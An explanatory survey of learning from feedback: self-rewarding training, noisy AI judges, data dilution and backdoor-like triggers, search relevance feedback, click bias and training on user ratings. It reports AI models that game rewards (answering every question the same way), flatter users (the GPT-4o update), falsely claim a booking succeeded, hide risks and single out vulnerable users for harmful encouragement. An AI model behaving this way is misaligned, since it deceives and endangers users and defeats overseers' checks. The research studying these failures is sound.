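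Models can filter out some of their bad judgements by checking for consistency. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. This stops the model from learning to favour whichever argument comes first, but it doesn't catch a bad argument that the model prefers in both orders. Training made the model "decisive but pliable", in the title's words.

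### Majority vote as a label

For questions with a short answer, a model can label its own work without a judge. It answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues used this method in *TTRL* (2025) to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from a mathematics competition without giving it the solutions. Accuracy rose from about 13% to about 40%. The same model also improved with random rewards in the study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, so rewarding the most common answer may explain only part of the gain.

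A simple case shows what self-labelling can do without outside information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model, which also serves as the reference. Putting this reward into the best solution of the penalised objective gives:

π_next(y | x) ∝ π_now(y | x) × exp( log π_now(y | x) / β ) = π_now(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

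Every round raises the model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them, so likely answers become more likely, whether or not they are right. The table shows two questions with two possible answers each. Here β is 1, so each round squares the probabilities before rescaling.

| Round | Right answer starts ahead | Right answer starts behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
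| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

If three questions in four are like the first and one is like the second, average accuracy rises from 55% to 73%, but accuracy on a quarter of the questions gets much worse. Pseudo-relevance feedback has the same pattern for the same reason. Voting often works better on real questions than in this example, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other, so the right answer can win with far fewer than half of the samples.

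### How long the gains last

Most of the improvement tends to come early. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), an 11-billion-parameter model learned from its own labels to judge answers about images. The first round improved its benchmark results by 10% on average, and later rounds added about 3% each. The model was still improving after four rounds, partly because a better judge could label more of the examples, and the share that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43%.

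*LegalDrill* (2026) also ran four rounds, on legal reasoning, and found that the first one or two brought most of the gain. It used a larger teacher model, so its result is weaker evidence about models that learn only from themselves. Yuda Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), linked the limit to the gap between how well a model verifies answers and how well it writes them. Each round narrows this gap, and in their experiments little of it remained after two or three rounds.

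With DPO, gains can also end because the two answers in a pair become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected answers improve together as training continues, leaving less contrast to learn from. Its method takes rejected answers from the original model and chosen answers from a more advanced one. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training. The current model's worst answer may be only slightly worse than its best, rather than a mistake, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for rejecting a model's current mistakes.

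Majority-vote training can fail more abruptly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that it worked well at first and even improved the labels for later training, but accuracy suddenly collapsed after long training. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which made every vote unanimous and earned the full reward.

Other failures are harder to notice. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own generated text, without preference labels. On a test of predicting people's occupations from their biographies, the gap between genders grew to between 14 and 20, while training on human text kept it between about 11 and 13. General test scores gave little warning because the gap grew before they fell much.

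There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Yi Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if its learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. The proof covers self-training without selection. A filter or judge can counteract these biases only if it doesn't have the same ones.

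### Random errors and shared errors

The effect of random errors on DPO is easy to calculate. For a correctly labelled pair, the strength of the push towards the better answer is s, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns. If the labels are the wrong way round, the push has strength 1 − s and points towards the worse answer. With a share e of labels flipped at random, the average push towards the better answer is:

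(1 − e) × s − e × (1 − s) = s − e

At the start this is 0.5 − e instead of 0.5, so the expected update shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its normal size, or 60% with 20% errors. The individual steps are as large as before, but more of them cancel out. Matching the precision of clean labels at this stage therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs.

| Labels flipped | Expected update left | Pairs needed, compared with clean labels |
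|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

The average push also stops sooner, when s has fallen to e. With 20% errors and β at 0.1, it stops once the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's has grown about a million-fold, so the model can still learn a lot despite random errors.

Wrong labels can do more harm in real training than in this calculation, which assumes a steady supply of new pairs. Actual datasets are limited, and a model that trains on the same wrong label several times can memorise it. Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler found in 2024 that raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points could lower a model's win rate by as much as 30 points. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a version of DPO that corrects for randomly flipped labels, but the developer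 has to know or estimate e.

Shared errors can push training towards an irrelevant quality, such as length, which is worse than weakening the update. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. A judge always chooses correctly in those pairs, but in the other half it picks the longer, worse answer 40% of the time, so its overall error rate is 20%. In the table, 1 means that training always pushes towards a quality at full strength, and 0 means that the pushes cancel out.

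| Judge | Push towards better answers | Push towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20% random errors | 0.6 | 0 |
| 20% errors that favour length | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both flawed judges have the same accuracy, and both preserve 60% of the useful signal. But the second also trains the model to write longer answers, and collecting more of its labels only makes the model learn this bias more precisely. A developer who knows only a judge's accuracy therefore can't tell how much harm its labels will do.

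Combining judges can help only when their errors differ. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some of their errors.

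### How good are AI judges?

AI judges do well when quality is easy to recognise, but much less well when even experts find it hard to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

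The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, while other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Most models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of individual models is not very reliable.

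If all the disagreements were random errors, labels that are 60% accurate would leave 20% of the normal DPO update, and labels that are 77% accurate would leave 54%. But some errors are systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Judging each pair in both orders removes much of this effect.

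Another bias is harder to remove. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they had the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Training on labels with this bias would probably teach a model to write proposals that match the question closely, even when the research is worse.

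The human labels aren't a perfect standard either, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. Before filtering and discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. They had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion.

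Other tests also found biased or unstable judgements. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound research proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, because it approved nearly everything. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts. A developer who uses only one prompt would get consistent labels and might never notice that another prompt would change them.

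### Can good data dilute the errors?

Adding correct labels helps if the errors are random. Adding an equal number of correct pairs cuts a 20% error rate to 10%, which raises the expected update from 60% to 80% of its full size. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding correct labels can fail when the bad examples share a recognisable feature.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training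 on only the original 5,000 lists for the same length of time produced no German, so longer training alone doesn't explain the result.

The effect also occurred with visible examples and harmful behaviour. In one experiment, 600 outdated bird names were paired with the name Michael. Adding 20,000 modern ones without "Michael" raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. In another experiment, the bad examples were reward hacks, each under a prompt that asked for them. A model trained only on these gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. Replacing 80% of them with clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed close to the untrained model's.

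Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples show the model which feature matters. In the bad examples, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so either could explain the German. Training links the German mainly to the task, the larger feature, so the model shows no German in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Query zones single out the words specific to Mac drives in a similar way.

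Their simplified model puts the strength of the learned behaviour at:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c / n_p + c / ( a + q × n_c ) )

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples.
- q measures how similar the clean examples' task is to the bad ones', from 0 to 1.
- a and c set how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, the feature found only in the bad examples.

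With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and adding more of it does not change L. In the experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions did reduce the German answers to 0%.

Diluting bad data with good data often works as expected in other settings. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which poisoning less than about 5% of preference data failed to create a universal backdoor, and another in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped a trait from spreading. Their own language-model experiments don't show that dilution makes ordinary labelling mistakes worse, because they used two small models, deliberately poisoned data and supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. The greater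 concern is a judge that is wrong about one recognisable kind of prompt, such as legal questions. Good labels on everything else might teach the model to confine the error to legal questions, where a general test could miss it.

### A check from outside

Pseudo-relevance feedback has no independent way to check whether a document is relevant. The second search uses the same collection and the same kind of matching as the first, so errors in the first carry over to the second. The TREC Robust track, which focused on difficult queries from 2003 to 2005, found that the most promising way to improve results on them was to take expansion terms from other collections, such as the web. Another collection can also mislead, but it is less likely to produce the same errors.

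Some self-training has a much stronger check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, attempts mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean and learns from those that the Lean checker accepts. The model produces its own examples, but the checker rejects invalid proofs, however confident or persuasive they sound. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, the system gets no successful example to learn from, whereas pseudo-relevance feedback could produce a false one.

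Experiments can provide a similar check on research judgement. If a model and an expert disagree about which of two experiments will work better, running both can show that the model was right. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts, which cannot show this.

A check can miss errors it doesn't test for. A program can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. The second problem may explain why, in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, filtering by majority vote eventually worked better on some tasks than filtering by the known correct answer. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

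## What happens when the feedback comes from users?

Real users give much less feedback than most methods assume, and their feedback is a biased measure of quality. They can judge only what the system shows them, they often reward answers that please them, and over time the system can change what they want. Search engineers can correct for much of the bias in what people see, but nobody has an equally good correction for flattery or changed preferences.

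### Did searchers want negative feedback?

Between 1996 and 2001, Nicholas Belkin's group at Rutgers University tested relevance feedback with people instead of simulations. In an early study that Ruthven and Lalmas describe, participants could mark documents as relevant or non-relevant, and the system suggested words to add to the query with positive or negative weights. People liked having both options, but they didn't find negative feedback very useful. Some found negative judgments harder to make, and with limited time they avoided a feature whose effects they couldn't predict. They also feared that rejecting one document would push good ones down the ranking, because they had no way to tell the system why they had rejected it.

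That fear was reasonable, because in the first jaguar example, rejecting the car review lowered the weight of "jaguar", the one word the user had typed. Another worry was stemming, which reduces related words to a common stem. A crude stemmer turns both "organisation" and "organ" into "organ", so a penalty on one also falls on the other.

Belkin's group tried to fix this with a different rule, described in its review of the whole series, *Iterative exploration, design and evaluation of support for query reformulation*. A word that occurs in relevant documents counts as good even if rejected documents contain it too. Only words that occur in rejected documents and nowhere else get a negative weight, as signs of the wrong context. Under this rule, rejecting the car review gives "engine" a negative weight but not "jaguar".

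The group could not show that the rule helped, although it made sense. *Rutgers' TREC-6 Interactive Track Experience* (1997) compared a system that used positive and negative feedback with one that used only positive feedback. The task was to find documents about as many aspects of a topic as possible. People found 53% of the aspects with negative feedback and 46% without it, but with four people per system and three searches each, the difference was not significant. The next year's study found no benefit either, though its abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (1998) suggests that the implementation may have been at fault.

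### What "not relevant" leaves out

A document can be non-relevant because it is on the wrong topic, covers the right topic too briefly, or is good but less good than another. Ruthven and Lalmas argue that this makes rejection harder than approval. People can usually point to what makes a document relevant, but they often reject one for something it lacks. A thumbs-down in a chatbot is just as ambiguous. The answer may have been false, too long, or a refusal the user disliked, but the label in the training data is the same in each case.

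The effect of a rejection is also hard to see. If a searcher wrongly marks a document as relevant, odd results appear on the next page and they can correct the mistake. A wrong rejection removes documents that the searcher never learns about. Tripathi and colleagues object that positive feedback hides documents too, because a page has room for only so many results. They are right, but a mistaken approval still leaves visible evidence. Chatbot users see even less of their feedback's effect, since a rating usually changes nothing in the current conversation.

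Some of the dislike of negative feedback has nothing to do with its effects. Tripathi and colleagues gave 20 students the same pages of ten search results twice. The students flagged the relevant papers one time and the non-relevant papers the other, knowing that every unflagged paper would count as the opposite. Fourteen preferred flagging relevant papers, and 12 thought it was faster, but the two tasks took 4.2 and 4.0 minutes on average, and 89.7% of the judgements were the same. The students never saw any new results, so fear of losing good documents can't have affected how they flagged the papers. The experiment forced them to judge every paper, but the greater problem in practice is that people don't judge results at all.

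### How many people used it?

Micheline Beaulieu tested three versions of query expansion in a working university library catalogue, with people looking for books they wanted. One version expanded the query automatically after the user said a book was the kind of thing they were looking for. The other two suggested terms and let the user choose, and the later of these had a clearer screen that showed the effect of each choice. The last column below is the product of the first two figures, a rough estimate of how many searches benefited.

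| Version | Tried it | Found more relevant items, if tried | Benefited overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expansion | 33% | 50% | 16.5% |
| User chooses terms, original screen | 11% | 31% | 3.4% |
| User chooses terms, improved screen | 19.5% | 46% | 9.0% |

Giving people more control made them less likely to use the feature and less likely to benefit from it. Half of the users of the original screen said it was hard to choose terms, and about a quarter edited their query by hand instead.

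In 1997, Mark Magennis and Keith van Rijsbergen measured how much users could gain, at best, by choosing which terms to add to a query. They simulated a user who expanded each query by whichever number of suggested terms gave the best results over four rounds of feedback. The simulated user got better results than automatic expansion and improved more queries. Real people choosing from the suggestions never matched the simulated user, and mostly did worse than automatic expansion.

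The simulated user had an unfair advantage, because the researchers picked its choices after seeing how well they worked. Many relevance feedback results come from similarly ideal users. For example, Bi et al. and Ma and Lin both simulated someone who marks documents without making mistakes or getting impatient, so their gains better indicate what is possible with good judgements than what a search engine's users would get.

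People can do well when improving the query is the whole task. Jürgen Koenemann and Belkin asked 64 novices to write a good query for a filtering system, and those who could edit the suggested terms got the best results. But Ruthven and Lalmas describe another study in which people learned to use new expansion techniques in a laboratory and agreed that the techniques helped, then often stopped using them in ordinary searching.

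### Clicks and position

Search engines got round this reluctance by using clicks, which require no extra effort from the user. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Thorsten Joachims and colleagues used an eye tracker to find out what a click means. Participants searched Google for answers to set questions, and the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants. The table shows how often people clicked on each of these two results.

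| | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first choice | 42% | 12% |
| Google's second choice | 34% | 8% |

Whichever result was shown first got most of the clicks. Averaged over both positions, Google's first choice got 27% and its second choice 21%, so the first choice was probably somewhat better, but by much less than the fivefold gap between 42% and 8%. The study was small, so these figures are rough.

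The eye tracker showed that people looked at the top two results about equally often, so missing the second result doesn't fully explain why they clicked on the first. They also trusted Google to put the best result at the top.

Joachims and colleagues also checked his earlier rule that a clicked result is more relevant than the skipped ones above it. The rule's comparisons agreed with human judgements about 80% of the time, while human judges agreed with each other a little under 90% of the time.

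The rule can only produce preferences for a lower result over a higher one, so a system that learned from nothing else could satisfy every comparison by reversing its ranking. To correct this, Filip Radlinski and Joachims proposed in 2006 to swap neighbouring results at random. Each result in a pair then comes first half the time, so the one with more clicks is probably better.

Another remedy is to weight the clicks. Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel set out the standard method in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017). It assumes that:

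P(click) = P(user considers a result at this rank) × P(user finds this result relevant)

Dividing each click by the first factor gives an estimate of relevance. In the swapped results above, the top position got an average of 38% and the second position 10%, so a click on the second result should count 3.8 times as much. With this weight, the original 42% and 8% become 42 and 30, a ratio close to the 27 to 21 from showing both orders.

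The weights are large at low ranks, so a few stray clicks there can distort the estimate. In 2020 Ali Vardasbi, Harrie Oosterhuis and Maarten de Rijke showed that weighting also can't remove the clicks that bad results get because people trust the top position. Their correction uses weights and also subtracts an estimate of those clicks.

### Feedback loops

Weighting can't help a result that nobody sees, so if a system ranks by past clicks, its early choices can become permanent. With the click rates above, if two videos are equally good, the one that happened to start on top has 380 clicks after 1,000 visits and the other has 100, so the system keeps them in that order. If the system shows only one video at a time, the other gets no clicks, however good it is.

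In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated a feedback loop in which users chose items partly because the system recommended them, and the system then trained on those choices. Users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified, without making the users better off. The users who lost most tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to the choices of similar users.

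In principle, people can break a loop by rejecting what they don't want. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested this on YouTube in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. For each volunteer, the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a control group, none. Mozilla then measured how many similar recommendations each kind prevented.

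| Feedback sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The most specific request worked best, probably because a channel is easy to identify, whereas "not interested" doesn't specify what the user objects to.

A later study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, 2023), found almost the opposite. It used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page. Those accounts had no other viewing history and could press the button indefinitely, while Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed viewing. As in the library trials, a tool that works for an ideal user may do little for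 an ordinary one. In a survey by the same researchers, 44% of American YouTube users didn't know the button existed.

### What people tell chatbots

A chatbot normally shows one answer, so there is no ranking and no skipped result to compare it with. A user may praise an answer without knowing that the model could have written a much better one. But users can also reply in words, which gives developers much more feedback than ratings do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that more than half of what users wrote in the later turns of long conversations contained some feedback, such as a rephrased request or a correction, though praise was rare.

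Praise was also sometimes a bad sign. In conversations from a website where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many were attempts to get round the model's safety training, and the users were praising the model to encourage it to go on. In a collection of more everyday conversations, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests, so the meaning of praise depends on who is using the system and why.

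User feedback is hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had identified, and 39% of the turns it picked out contained none. Liu and colleagues then used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Vicuna, to favour answers that users had liked over ones they had complained about. KTO is related to DPO but learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. Mistral improved on most tests, but Vicuna stayed about the same on short questions and got worse on harder ones.

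The content of a complaint should be more useful than the fact that the user complained. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the answers using the complaints, then trained two models, including Vicuna, on the results. On short questions, Vicuna did better than it did after training on answers that the stronger model had written without seeing the complaints. On harder questions, both models did worse, possibly because the complaints had taught them to guess at unstated wishes, while the hard questions were already clear.

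Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is good and the tests are faulty. They asked a large and a small model to revise answers that users had complained about. The large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it, and the small one in 53% and 26%. Yet when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

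AI judges also scored the trained models in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, so those models may have improved more than the scores suggest. The share of fixed problems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from an AI judge whose verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a person's (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate test with errors that the researchers had planted, agreement was 0.81 and feedback still helped, raising the small model's rate of repair from 43% to 78%. Both tests concern the revision of a single answer, so they don't show whether training on many such revisions makes a model better.

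Even accurate feedback can be wrong for other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A search engine could apply that feedback to one query and then discard it, but a model trained on it might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. They estimate that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to all users who ask the same question.

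### Training on hearts

Meta has tested making ratings from real users part of the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would add a heart reaction to a message from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. They combined this reward model with the usual ones for helpfulness and safety, then compared the resulting models on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

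| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight it sometimes did so repeatedly to people who were still talking to it. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

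The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. To achieve it, training changed the model's tone for everyone, including the great majority of users who never react to anything. The heart model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom thank a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

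They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That correlation doesn't show that increasing the number of hearts a model gets will keep people coming back. People who already like the chatbot may give more hearts and also keep using it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage rash decisions. By 27 April, staff had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. They began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

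OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The model update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

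The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the problem, but it reports no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

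The trial measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Because the new reward came from the same kind of ratings, a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well in the trial. A trial with more users would have given a more precise result but would have been no better at detecting the flattery. Meta's researchers noticed their model's goodbyes because they also read its messages and counted words. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release and let qualitative doubts block the release, even if the trial results are good.

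### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

The usual explanation for such flattery is that people reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. More recent work suggests that the preference is real but small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how strongly each answer in three public preference datasets validated what the user had said. It then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating.

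| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Much of the overall preference for agreement was harmless, because users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. The last column matters more, because it covers cases where users were wrong on a moral or personal question. In those cases, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that took their side, while the annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured answers that didn't. This may be partly because the Arena voters had asked the questions themselves, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

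This fits the earlier finding if most features of an answer predict preferences only weakly, because a small effect can then rank near the top. A small effect can also matter a lot in training. By the calculation for biased judges, a 10.6% preference would push DPO towards validation at about a tenth of full strength in every round of training that uses such data.

Some flattery arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had said in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The study provides some evidence of one, although it used invented users and profiles.

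### When the system changes the user

Suppose someone gives good ratings to a news app that shows mostly crime stories. They may never have seen the alternatives, they may enjoy the stories without being better informed, or a year of crime stories may have made them want more. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, but the ratings look the same in all three cases.

| Problem | What the rating reflects | What can help |
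|---|---|---|
| Biased exposure | A choice among the few things on show | Showing some items at random, weighting clicks |
| Rewarded flattery | How the answer felt at the time | A separate measure of quality, later ratings |
| Changed preferences | What the user wants now, partly because of the system | Comparison with people who used a different system |

The ostensive model follows a user's changing interests. This is right when the change comes from the user, but a system can't determine from the feedback alone whether the user or the system caused the change.

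In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool always failed, and users gave bad ratings if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead. Those users' ratings were sincere, but the model had helped cause the experience they were rating.

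The most worrying result came from a therapy-like setting in which only some users rewarded the model for encouraging self-destructive behaviour. Even when these were 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them. Training favours this because encouraging everyone would lower the ratings from the other 98%, while encouraging only the vulnerable users raises their ratings without lowering anyone else's. The behaviour is also easy to miss, since a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users.

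These experiments show what a model can learn from user ratings, but they don't measure how often this happens. The researchers designed the users to reward harmful answers, and the descriptions of vulnerable users included clues that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues call the setting with harmful advice unrealistic. Still, the obvious precautions worked poorly. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests more than its behaviour, and using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

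A company that runs a mental-health chatbot has since looked for similar effects before releasing a model. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, wanted more users of the chatbot Ash to return. They trained a model to make 39 predictions about what a user would do next, some about the same behaviour over different lengths of time. They then tried rewarding different combinations of these predictions in simulated conversations. Rewarding only the user's agreement produced well over 90% of the gain in predicted returns that their best balanced mixture did. In a version that targeted both agreement and disagreement, users agreed 7.3 percentage points more often and showed fewer signs of distress, but also wrote about three fewer words per message. The researchers conclude that users showed less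 distress because they were confiding less, not because they felt better.

The mixture they chose for release also rewarded signs of progress, such as a user gaining an insight. In a live trial, it increased both returns and those signs. A live trial is better evidence than a simulation, and rewarding progress as well is a more careful design than maximising returns alone. But the company benefits when people come back, and the trial did not measure whether their symptoms improved. A person who returns may be getting better or may have become dependent on the chatbot.

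Telling these apart requires some idea of what the person would have wanted otherwise. In 2022 Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed that developers of recommender systems estimate this before release. Their method predicts how users' preferences would change under a new system and under a more neutral one, and can penalise the new system for the difference. They tested it only on simulated users, and developers still have to decide which system counts as neutral and which changes in people are acceptable.

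## How can one tell whether feedback has helped?

Feedback has helped if the system does better on documents or answers that nobody had judged, without doing much worse on any query or prompt. Scores on the judged examples can rise even if the system finds nothing new, and an average can rise while many individual results get worse. Search researchers developed tests for both problems, and several of those tests also work for language models.

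### Old documents in new places

Rocchio's rule moves a query towards the documents that the user marked as relevant, so those documents usually rank higher in the next search. The user has already seen them and gains nothing from the change, but it still raises measured precision and recall. In Harman's example, three relevant documents move from ranks 1, 4 and 8 to ranks 1, 2 and 4. If they are the only relevant ones, average precision rises from 0.63 to 0.92. Salton and Buckley call this kind of increase the ranking effect, as opposed to the true feedback effect.

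In 1971 Chang, Cirillo and Razon investigated three ways to remove the ranking effect, all of which Ide had suggested:

- **Residual collection.** The researcher deletes every document that the user has judged and scores the new query on the rest. This measures how well feedback finds the remaining relevant documents.
- **Freezing.** The judged documents keep their original ranks, and the new query reorders only the documents below them. This measures the whole search session, including the first page. A variant freezes the ranks only down to the last document that the user marked as relevant.
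- **Test and control groups.** The researcher splits the collection in half at random, uses feedback from one half to improve the query, and scores the old and new queries on the other half. This measures the quality of the new query itself.

Suppose the relevant documents for a query are at ranks 1, 4, 8, 14 and 20, and the user judges the top ten. The new query puts the three known relevant documents first and the seven rejected ones last. In one case, it leaves the unjudged documents in their old order. In the other, it moves the two relevant documents among them from fourth and tenth place to second and fifth. The table shows average precision.

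| What the researcher scores | Before feedback | After, same order | After, unseen documents move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole new ranking | 0.482 | 0.791 | 0.885 |
| The ranking with the top ten frozen | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.508 |
| The residual collection | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.450 |

Scoring the whole ranking gives a 64% gain even when feedback found nothing. When feedback does help, the measured gain is 5% with freezing, because three of the five relevant documents can't move, and 100% with the residual collection.

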